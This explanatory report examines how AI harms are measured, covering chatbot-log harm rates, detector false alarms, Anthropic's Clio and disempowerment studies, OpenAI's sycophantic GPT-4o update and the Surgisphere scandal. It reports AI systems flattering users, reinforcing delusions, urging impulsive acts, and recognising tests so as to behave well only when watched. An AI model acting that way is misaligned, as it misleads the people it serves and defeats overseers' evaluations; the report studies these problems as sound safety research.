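A report can describe a harm that nobody thought to measure. Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue in *Safe beyond sale* that many AI harms can't be reliably anticipated before release, so a company won't have built a detector for them. The AI Incident Database's two matching entries for 2024 were both individual suicides, and those two cases were reason enough to start looking for more. OpenAI didn't publish its figures on suicidal conversations until October 2025.

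Individual reports also contain details that a rate leaves out. When FDA's reviewers read the dabigatran reports, they looked for wrong doses, interactions with other drugs and unknown risk factors. They found no new risk factor and little sign that doctors were misusing the drug. If they had found a new risk factor, FDA could have warned doctors without knowing the bleeding rate.

Mandatory reporting would make those details more useful. Outsiders who study a news story can usually only guess why an AI system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root-cause analysis, including the outputs that contributed to it. With that information, investigators could tell whether two similar incidents had the same cause. A legal duty to report would also make the record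 depend less on which cases interest journalists.

Requiring companies to report harms wouldn't make the count complete, because they can report only the harms they learn about. The total also depends on the reporting rules. After NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting requirements in June 2025, companies could report fewer crashes even if their cars were no safer.

Governments would therefore need figures on use as well as harm. Stein and Dunlop point out that credit card companies already send anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics. AI companies could similarly report how many conversations their products handle each month, broken down by country, type of use and model version.

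## Estimating rare harms from chatbot logs

Incident databases don't record how much a system is used, but a chatbot company's own logs do. The company can sample its conversations, have an AI model label the worrying ones, and divide their number by the size of the sample. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates based on their logs. But the worst harms may turn up in only one conversation in a thousand. If so, and the labelling model wrongly flags even slightly more than one in a thousand harmless conversations, most of its flags will be false alarms.

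### OpenAI's figures for users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of three problems while using ChatGPT. It also reported that an updated model gave far fewer "undesired" responses, meaning ones that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
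|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall on hard test prompts, automatic grading | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall on hard conversations, graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. With that many users, the shares in the first row would equal about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups, with some people in more than one group.

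These are counts of people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. The weekly shares also can't be converted into yearly ones. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15 per cent of users, but if they were different people each week, it would be nearly 8 per cent.

The reductions in undesired responses are hard to compare. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two rows compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was likely to score poorly on them.

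The figures from real traffic avoid that problem, but OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the grader. OpenAI had also started sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks, which may have changed the conversations. It published only the relative fall in bad responses, so outsiders can't work out how many remained.

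Even clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of responses. If half the responses were bad, two people guessing at random would agree on 50 per cent. Still, all nine figures show an improvement of at least 39 per cent, so ChatGPT probably got better at handling these conversations, though the size of the improvement is much less certain.

### How false alarms swamp a rare event

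In a footnote, OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its own detector, or say whether it corrected the published shares for errors.

The correction is simple once both numbers are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI graders and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Flags come from real cases that the detector catches and from other cases that it flags by mistake:

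observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of real cases and flags 0.22 per cent of users. The 0.22 per cent is the sum of OpenAI's figures for psychosis or mania and for suicidal planning, ignoring any overlap.

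| Specificity | True rate | Share of flagged users who are real cases | Real cases among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.275% | 100% | 2.2 million |
| 99.99% | 0.26% | 95% | 2.1 million |
| 99.9% | 0.15% | 55% | 1.2 million |
| 99.8% | 0.025% | 9% | 200,000 |

A drop in specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent cuts the estimate to a sixth. Sensitivity, the share of real cases the detector catches, matters much less. Halving it from 80 to 40 per cent, with specificity at 99.9 per cent, would double the estimate from 0.15 to 0.30 per cent.

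At a specificity of 99.78 per cent, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and below that the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and sets negative rates to zero. Its classifier was right about 91 of 94 pairs of comments that were not similar, which is accurate enough to study something common. But even a perfect score on 94 pairs would not have ruled out a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent, which is far too high for studying an event that affects one user in a thousand.

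Measuring specificity precisely enough requires a lot of human review. To estimate a false alarm rate of around 0.1 per cent to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 380,000 conversations that contain no real case.

Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If 550 out of 1,000 flagged users are real cases, then the detector caught real cases amounting to 0.12 per cent of all users, with a margin of error below 0.01 percentage points. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases. If the detector's sensitivity is 80 per cent, about 3 in 10,000 unflagged users would be missed cases, so a reviewer would have to check about 33,000 unflagged users to find ten. Reading people's conversations about suicide is also a serious intrusion.

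Detection errors distort trends in the estimated rate as well as its level. If the true rate halves from 0.15 to 0.075 per cent while specificity stays at 99.9 per cent, the share of users flagged falls by only 27 per cent. If the true rate stays the same but a new version of the detector raises specificity to 99.95 per cent, the share flagged falls by 23 per cent. Because the two declines are similar, a company that sees only the flags could easily conclude that its chatbot had improved when only the detector had.

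OpenAI's figures give some evidence that its flags aren't just random errors. The share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with such signs. If users send an average of 20 messages a week, flagged users must have averaged about three flagged messages each. Random errors would mostly produce one flag per user. But a detector can also wrongly flag the same person repeatedly, for example a novelist who spends a week writing about a character with delusions.

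*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for measuring rare events. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses it to estimate every day what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. The system samples risky and popular posts more often so that the sample contains enough violations to count. It then weights each post to cancel out its extra chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much.

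An AI model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. They check posts sampled the same way as the rest, because a detector's error rates on a convenient set of examples may not hold for real traffic. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction once the false alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. For the 0.22 per cent example, that would mean a specificity of 99.978 per cent or lower.

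### Clio

Anthropic has built a tool called Clio for studying Claude conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. Software then groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and analysts see only the remaining summaries and totals. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

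The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. That is accurate enough to find out what people use Claude for, but the 6 per cent error rate is 60 times the rate of an event that occurs in 0.1 per cent of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

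Clio is better at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. It identified a network of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they were part of a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. (For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic turns off the rule that discards small groups, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts.)

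Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers flagged 60 per cent of conversations in a group about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

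A detector's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the topic of conversation, and a correction based on last year's mix of topics may be wrong for this year's. Tamkin and colleagues found these mistakes by treating another Claude model's judgments as correct, so they would have missed any errors both systems made.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In some conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that the government was spying on them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest and told the user how long to wait before sending each one.

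The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, screened out those that seemed irrelevant, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on several scales and looked for signs that the user had been affected.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
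|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | 0.3% | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own | None found | 0 |

With so many conversations, chance error is small. The 95 per cent interval for users who adopted a distorted belief is 0.045 to 0.052 per cent. But that interval assumes Opus labelled every conversation correctly.

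To check the severity ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's ratings matched 74 per cent of these exactly and were within one level of 96 per cent. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, and the published rates for severe cases depend on distinguishing them.

The screening step reduces false alarms, because a harmless conversation is counted as severe only if both models misjudge it. But if Opus wrongly rated 1 per cent of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.07 per cent, nearly all of the 0.076 per cent reported for distorted beliefs. A check of 50 conversations can't rule out a 1 per cent error rate.

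The researchers found some false alarms in their own results. They designed one scale to detect users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged many who made Claude call *them* "Master". This was the second most common type of relationship in the flagged conversations. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. If Opus made more mistakes in emotional conversations, that could explain part of this gap, but its error rate would have to differ greatly between topics to explain all of it.

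Classifier errors matter less when the behaviour is common. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic reports on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too readily, in 9 per cent of them, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. If the grader had 80 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, the corrected overall figure would still be 9 per cent. The same grader would be useless for estimating a rate of 0.1 per cent, because it would raise about 25 false alarms for every real case it caught.

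### When the detector finds nothing

Sharma and colleagues found no users who had clearly adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own. By the rule of three, no cases in 1.5 million conversations would put the rate below 2 in a million. But the researchers had also found no examples on which to test their detector, so nobody knows whether it would recognise a real case. They warn against treating the result as evidence that such cases don't exist.

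If the sensitivity is known, the upper bound after seeing no cases in *n* conversations is about

3 / (*n* × sensitivity).

When detection has several stages, their sensitivities multiply. Suppose a screening model keeps 88 per cent of real cases, a classifier flags 80 per cent of those, and a human reviewer confirms 90 per cent of those flagged. Together they catch 63 per cent of real cases, which raises the bound for a million conversations from 3 per million to 4.7 per million.

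The detector's sensitivity is also an estimate. If a company tests its detector on ten known cases and the detector catches eight, the 95 per cent interval for its sensitivity runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. A cautious analyst would use the lower figure, which gives a bound of about 6 in a million. A company may have only a handful of known cases of a rare harm, so it may never be able to estimate the sensitivity much more precisely.

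The correction formula can't solve the problem, because if a detector flags nothing, the formula estimates a true rate of zero or less, whatever the detector's sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case in which that estimate would have been badly wrong. Their company, Lumivate, runs an AI agent that takes orders for food and drink brands, and they tested it on computer-generated conversations with a coffee chain's customers. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them found 23 distinct defects.

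The AI model that graded the conversations wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220. But the scoring form had no category for problems such as losing track of the customer's order, so the model filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The quality check didn't use the scores or the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The 22 per cent detection rate in another batch comes from one small company's test traffic, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. Any company that counts only the outputs of its final filter could make the same mistake.

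One way to measure a detector's sensitivity is to plant artificial cases in the logs and count how many it flags, although real cases may be harder to recognise. Anthropic had a related problem in 2026, when outside researchers using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations where they could check the answers. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on real Claude traffic.

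### Who and what the logs leave out

Even a perfect detector can only find cases in the conversations it scans. Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude conversations from Claude's business customers and from every company that uses the model through Anthropic's API. Some customers also have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. The missing traffic could include a therapy app or a companion chatbot built on Claude, whose users may be more vulnerable than average. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer normally gets no logs.

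The mix of users differs between products too. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were about software. A chatbot with fewer programmers would probably have a higher overall rate of disempowerment potential even if it gave the same answers. Anyone comparing Claude with ChatGPT would need separate rates for each kind of conversation.

Chatbot logs record accounts and conversations, which don't match one-to-one with people. Someone with two ChatGPT accounts counts as two users, and someone who discusses work with ChatGPT and a breakup with Claude may look untroubled in OpenAI's logs. Heavy users also contribute more conversations to a random sample. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic started with 1 million conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Sharma and colleagues report rates per conversation, so their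 figures don't show how many people were affected.

Much of the harm happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues could tell that users regretted sending a message Claude had written only if those users returned to the same conversation and said so. They therefore think their figures for people actually affected are probably too low. That is plausible, but it holds only if false alarms are rarer than missed cases. A survey of users some weeks later would help, like the monthly one the device manufacturer in FDA's example sent its patients. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive advice from Claude.

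The product may also change during the study. OpenAI released its updated model on 3 October 2025, so an average for that month would mix conversations with the old and new versions. Sharma and colleagues limited this problem by using a single week, but it was the week before Christmas, which may not be typical of the year. Their sample still combined several models, with Sonnet 4.5 handling about 62 per cent of conversations, Haiku 4.5 22 per cent and Opus 4.5 13 per cent. The average rate of severe potential to distort beliefs was 0.076 per cent, but if Haiku's rate were three times that of the other models, it would be 0.16 per cent and theirs 0.05 per cent.

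Longer-term trends had to come from conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. Disempowerment potential rose in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models could be responsible, but users may also have become more willing to share personal problems, or different users may have started rating conversations. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of it.

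### Real use and recognisable tests

Despite these gaps, logs record how a model behaves with real users. Tests are becoming a less reliable substitute because some models can recognise them, as Rao and colleagues note. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that traditional evaluations are especially easy for models to tell from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its bad behaviour will appear in the logs but not in the test results.

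Real users also do things that test designers may not think of. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of guidance conversations where the user pushed back against its answer, compared with 9 per cent of the others. It then tested new models on real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Tests built from real conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, so logs can improve testing as well as complement it.

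Logs are most useful for behaviour that is fairly common and visible in the text, such as flattery. They are much weaker evidence about harms that are rare or develop slowly, and about behaviour that a model conceals. A model that can recognise a test may also be able to write answers that a grader won't flag, particularly if the grader comes from the same developer and has the same blind spots. A harm that appears in the logs may already have happened to someone, so a company can't rely on logs to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

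## GPT-4o's sycophantic update and the value of user ratings

Chat logs show what a chatbot wrote, but rarely whether it helped the user. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem to provide that information, because they come from the person who received the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI relied partly on such ratings when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too agreeable.

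### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

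Before the release, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

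Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers' impressions were therefore the only evidence OpenAI had against the good figures, and it based its decision on the figures.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

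OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. It also promised to train the model away from sycophancy and let more users test models before release.

In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI made more specific promises. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It would also announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

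### Ratings as a surrogate outcome

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure something quicker in its place, called a surrogate outcome. The FDA relied on one when it approved selinexor based on tumour responses instead of survival. A thumbs-up is a surrogate for whether an answer helped the user. Even a surrogate closely associated with the real outcome can mislead, because a treatment may affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture.

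The classic example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress those beats seemed likely to save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so by the surrogate measure, treatment had already worked in everyone they randomised. Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.5), and there was about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the results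 especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm.

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. The treatment should make no further difference to the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value. For ChatGPT, this would mean that conversations with the same rating left people equally well off, whichever model version they had used. OpenAI describes no such check in either account. Without one, a larger A/B test would only have produced the same misleading result more precisely.

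### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured approval and a possible harm in the same people. In one of their three preregistered experiments, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that affirmed the user's actions or one that didn't. People who talked to the affirming model rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They were also 25 per cent more convinced they had been in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

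The other two experiments used imagined conflicts in which most people would blame the user, and willingness to make repairs fell by 21 and 28 per cent. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an affirming one.

As in CAST, the surrogate improved while the outcome got worse. But the outcome here, willingness to apologise, is itself a surrogate, because nobody checked whether the relationships suffered. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the difference in ratings may reflect participants marking down disapproval more than rewarding flattery.

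In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions, including one with no special instructions. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Separately, they measured how often each version gave the right final answer to a factual question after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The table shows how many points higher each version's respect and satisfaction ratings were than the accuracy-first version's, on a five-point scale.

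| Instructions to the model | Correct answers under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the most accurate version least, but they didn't like the sycophantic versions any better than the ordinary one. If the same is true of real products, a company that relies on ratings could miss a large fall in accuracy and then reject the update that would fix it. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. Naveed and Fain also couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and there was no detectable difference in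 the quality of the final emails.

Many people, but far from all, prefer a flattering chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

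These were all short experiments with recruited participants. Sharma and colleagues looked at real thumbs ratings in a sample of more than 500,000 Claude interactions. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, meaning they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief also got a higher share. But when users seemed to have acted against their own values, the share was well below average, probably because many of them said they regretted it.

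Ratings therefore seem to reflect the harms that users notice. If Claude has persuaded someone that the government is spying on them, that person has no reason to press thumbs-down. However, the comparison isn't randomised, and people who come to a chatbot for confirmation may give higher ratings whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

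### Who presses the button

Users rarely rate AI responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and about 2 per cent of their conversations contained a rating. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study at eBay, found that companies often don't explain how users would benefit from giving feedback, which is likely one reason ratings are rare.

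Comments that users type into the chat are also a skewed sample. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25 per cent of user messages contained positive feedback, since satisfied users often leave without commenting. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts that led to positively received answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some of those users may have been pleased that the model complied with a request it should have refused.

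An A/B test doesn't solve this problem, because the company randomises who gets each model but not who rates it. Suppose 100,000 people use each version and 90 per cent are satisfied with either. With the old version, 0.5 per cent of satisfied users and 2 per cent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, which gives 450 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, or 69 per cent positive. The new version is warmer, so 1 per cent of satisfied users leave a rating. That gives 900 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, or 82 per cent positive, even though the share of satisfied users hasn't changed.

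The company could avoid this error by surveying a random sample of users and getting nearly all of them to respond. It would then know how satisfied its users were, but not whether the product had harmed them.

### When the rating also trains the model

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward signal in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. Training a model on ratings can make them stop indicating benefit to users, even if they did before.

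Suppose a reply's rating is its usefulness plus its flattery, and each point of flattery does the user half a point of harm. Suppose also that, among ordinary replies, usefulness and flattery follow independent bell curves of the same width. A reply rated 10 points above average is then, on average, 5 points more useful and 5 points more flattering. Its net benefit to the user is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points above average, so an analyst who studied these replies would correctly conclude that higher ratings mean better answers.

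Now suppose that training can change flattery more easily than usefulness, so that flattery varies twice as much among the replies the model tries out. Its variance is then four times as large, and it accounts for four-fifths of any gain in ratings. A 10-point gain consists of 2 points of usefulness and 8 of flattery, and the net benefit is 2 − 4, or −2 points. Users are worse off, even though ratings have risen as much as before. An A/B test that uses the same ratings will count all 8 points of flattery as improvement.

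Other reward signals can counteract this. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model, a model that scores replies during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. That is better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also means that this preference model wouldn't reliably train the behaviour away. The AI grader that judged the answers was inconsistent, so the test may have missed a small effect.

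OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with answers that people regret a week later, but not with users who have become dependent on ChatGPT and are happy about it. Return visits have the same weakness as a measure, and HH did well on those too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of benefit, although the explanation may be that lonely people use ChatGPT more. In October 2025, OpenAI nevertheless set staff a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

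### What the complaints caught

User feedback also helped expose the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery right away. One of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals over the weekend. By Sunday, two days after completing the rollout, it had decided to act.

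Unlike a rating, a complaint describes what went wrong, so OpenAI's staff could check the problem by trying the same prompt. A complaint can also come from someone who saw the response only in a screenshot and had not been flattered by it. A few clear examples can be enough to start an investigation, even when many mildly pleased users outweigh a few alarmed ones in the average score.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Such praise can be a warning sign if somebody reads it, but the same experiences recorded as thumbs-up ratings would have counted in the model's favour.

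But people complain most readily about a change that is sudden and obvious. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, by Altman's account, and it stayed the default. Complaints can also push a company towards a less safe product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August with GPT-5, which outside experts judged safer, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman was promising to let ChatGPT act like a friend again.

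### Which conclusions ratings can support

User feedback is more useful for showing that a harm exists than for reaching the other three kinds of safety conclusion. A thumbs-down can lead a reviewer to a conversation that shows the harm, though the rating alone isn't enough evidence. Reviewers can't calculate a harm rate from ratings, because so few people rate and some harmed users press thumbs-up. For the same reasons, an absence of thumbs-down ratings doesn't show that a severe harm is absent, or even rare.

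Companies most want ratings for comparing two versions of a model. A randomised test can show which version gets better ratings, but a claim about safety also requires evidence that better-rated conversations are less harmful. OpenAI could have looked for that evidence before releasing HH by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations from both versions, including the many that nobody rated, without knowing which version wrote each answer or how the user rated it. The reviewers would at least have seen the flattery, though not what users did after closing the chat.

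## Who can inspect the data: Surgisphere and AI company logs

Only OpenAI had ChatGPT's logs, so outsiders couldn't have checked its conversations for flattery before the GPT-4o update. Readers of a harm rate published by OpenAI or Anthropic have to trust that the company's records are genuine and complete. Medical journals trusted a data company called Surgisphere in the same way in 2020, and two of them had to retract papers.

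### The Surgisphere study

On 22 May 2020, The Lancet published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that President Trump and others had promoted against Covid-19. The data came from Surgisphere, which Live Science calls an obscure US analytics company, and whose founder co-wrote the study with three others. The study reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Among patients who took neither drug, 9.3 per cent died in hospital, compared with 18.0 per cent of those who took hydroxychloroquine alone. After adjustment for other differences, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (1.22 to 1.46).

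The World Health Organization responded by pausing recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its randomised trial of Covid-19 treatments. Recruitment restarted on 3 June, after an independent safety board found no cause for concern, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The pause lasted more than a week and delayed a trial that could have tested the observational study's conclusion.

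Other scientists soon raised questions about the database and its owner, The Scientist reports. On 28 May, the statistician James Watson and more than 100 other researchers published an open letter to the authors and The Lancet. The letter and press reports pointed out several oddities:

- The study had 73 deaths in five Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded only 67.
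- Its African figures implied that hospitals working with Surgisphere had treated about a quarter of the continent's known cases and seen 40 per cent of its deaths, while keeping detailed electronic records.
- The average daily dose of hydroxychloroquine was 100 milligrams above FDA's recommendation, although two-thirds of the patients were in North America.
- Patients' characteristics varied surprisingly little from one continent to another.

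The authors had also not named the hospitals or released their data. Surgisphere said the Australian figure included an Asian hospital listed under the wrong continent. The Lancet then printed a correction that cut the number of Australian patients from about 600 to 63 and left the conclusions unchanged.

The three authors from outside Surgisphere arranged an independent review. The reviewers were to establish where the database entries came from, confirm that the database was complete, and repeat the analyses (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report from an ISO audit, saying this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper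 on 4 June, 13 days after publication.

The New England Journal of Medicine retracted another Surgisphere study the same day. *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (American College of Cardiology, 2020) quotes the letter in which that study's authors admitted that not all of them had had access to the raw data. In both retractions, the authors could say only that they couldn't vouch for Surgisphere's records, and neither retraction established whether the company had invented them.

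### What a good analysis cannot check

The Lancet study adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity, matched patients by propensity score, and estimated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain its result. The E-value formula used for eflornithine gives 2.0 for the study's hazard ratio of 1.34, so a weak confounder couldn't have produced that result alone. But this calculation assumes that the patients existed and that their outcomes were as recorded.

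Similarly, a protocol written in advance can show that nobody chose the analysis to suit the result, but not that 671 hospitals sent in their records. Repeating the analysis under other assumptions doesn't help either, since every version uses the same records. A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the records are real, because someone who invents records can make it as narrow as they like.

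Invented data may even do better than real data on some of FDA's other reliability factors, such as completeness and consistency across sites. Checking its provenance would expose it. This means looking for a hospital contract, a record of the transfer, and someone at the hospital who remembers sending the file. The reviewers therefore needed Surgisphere's client contracts as well as its dataset.

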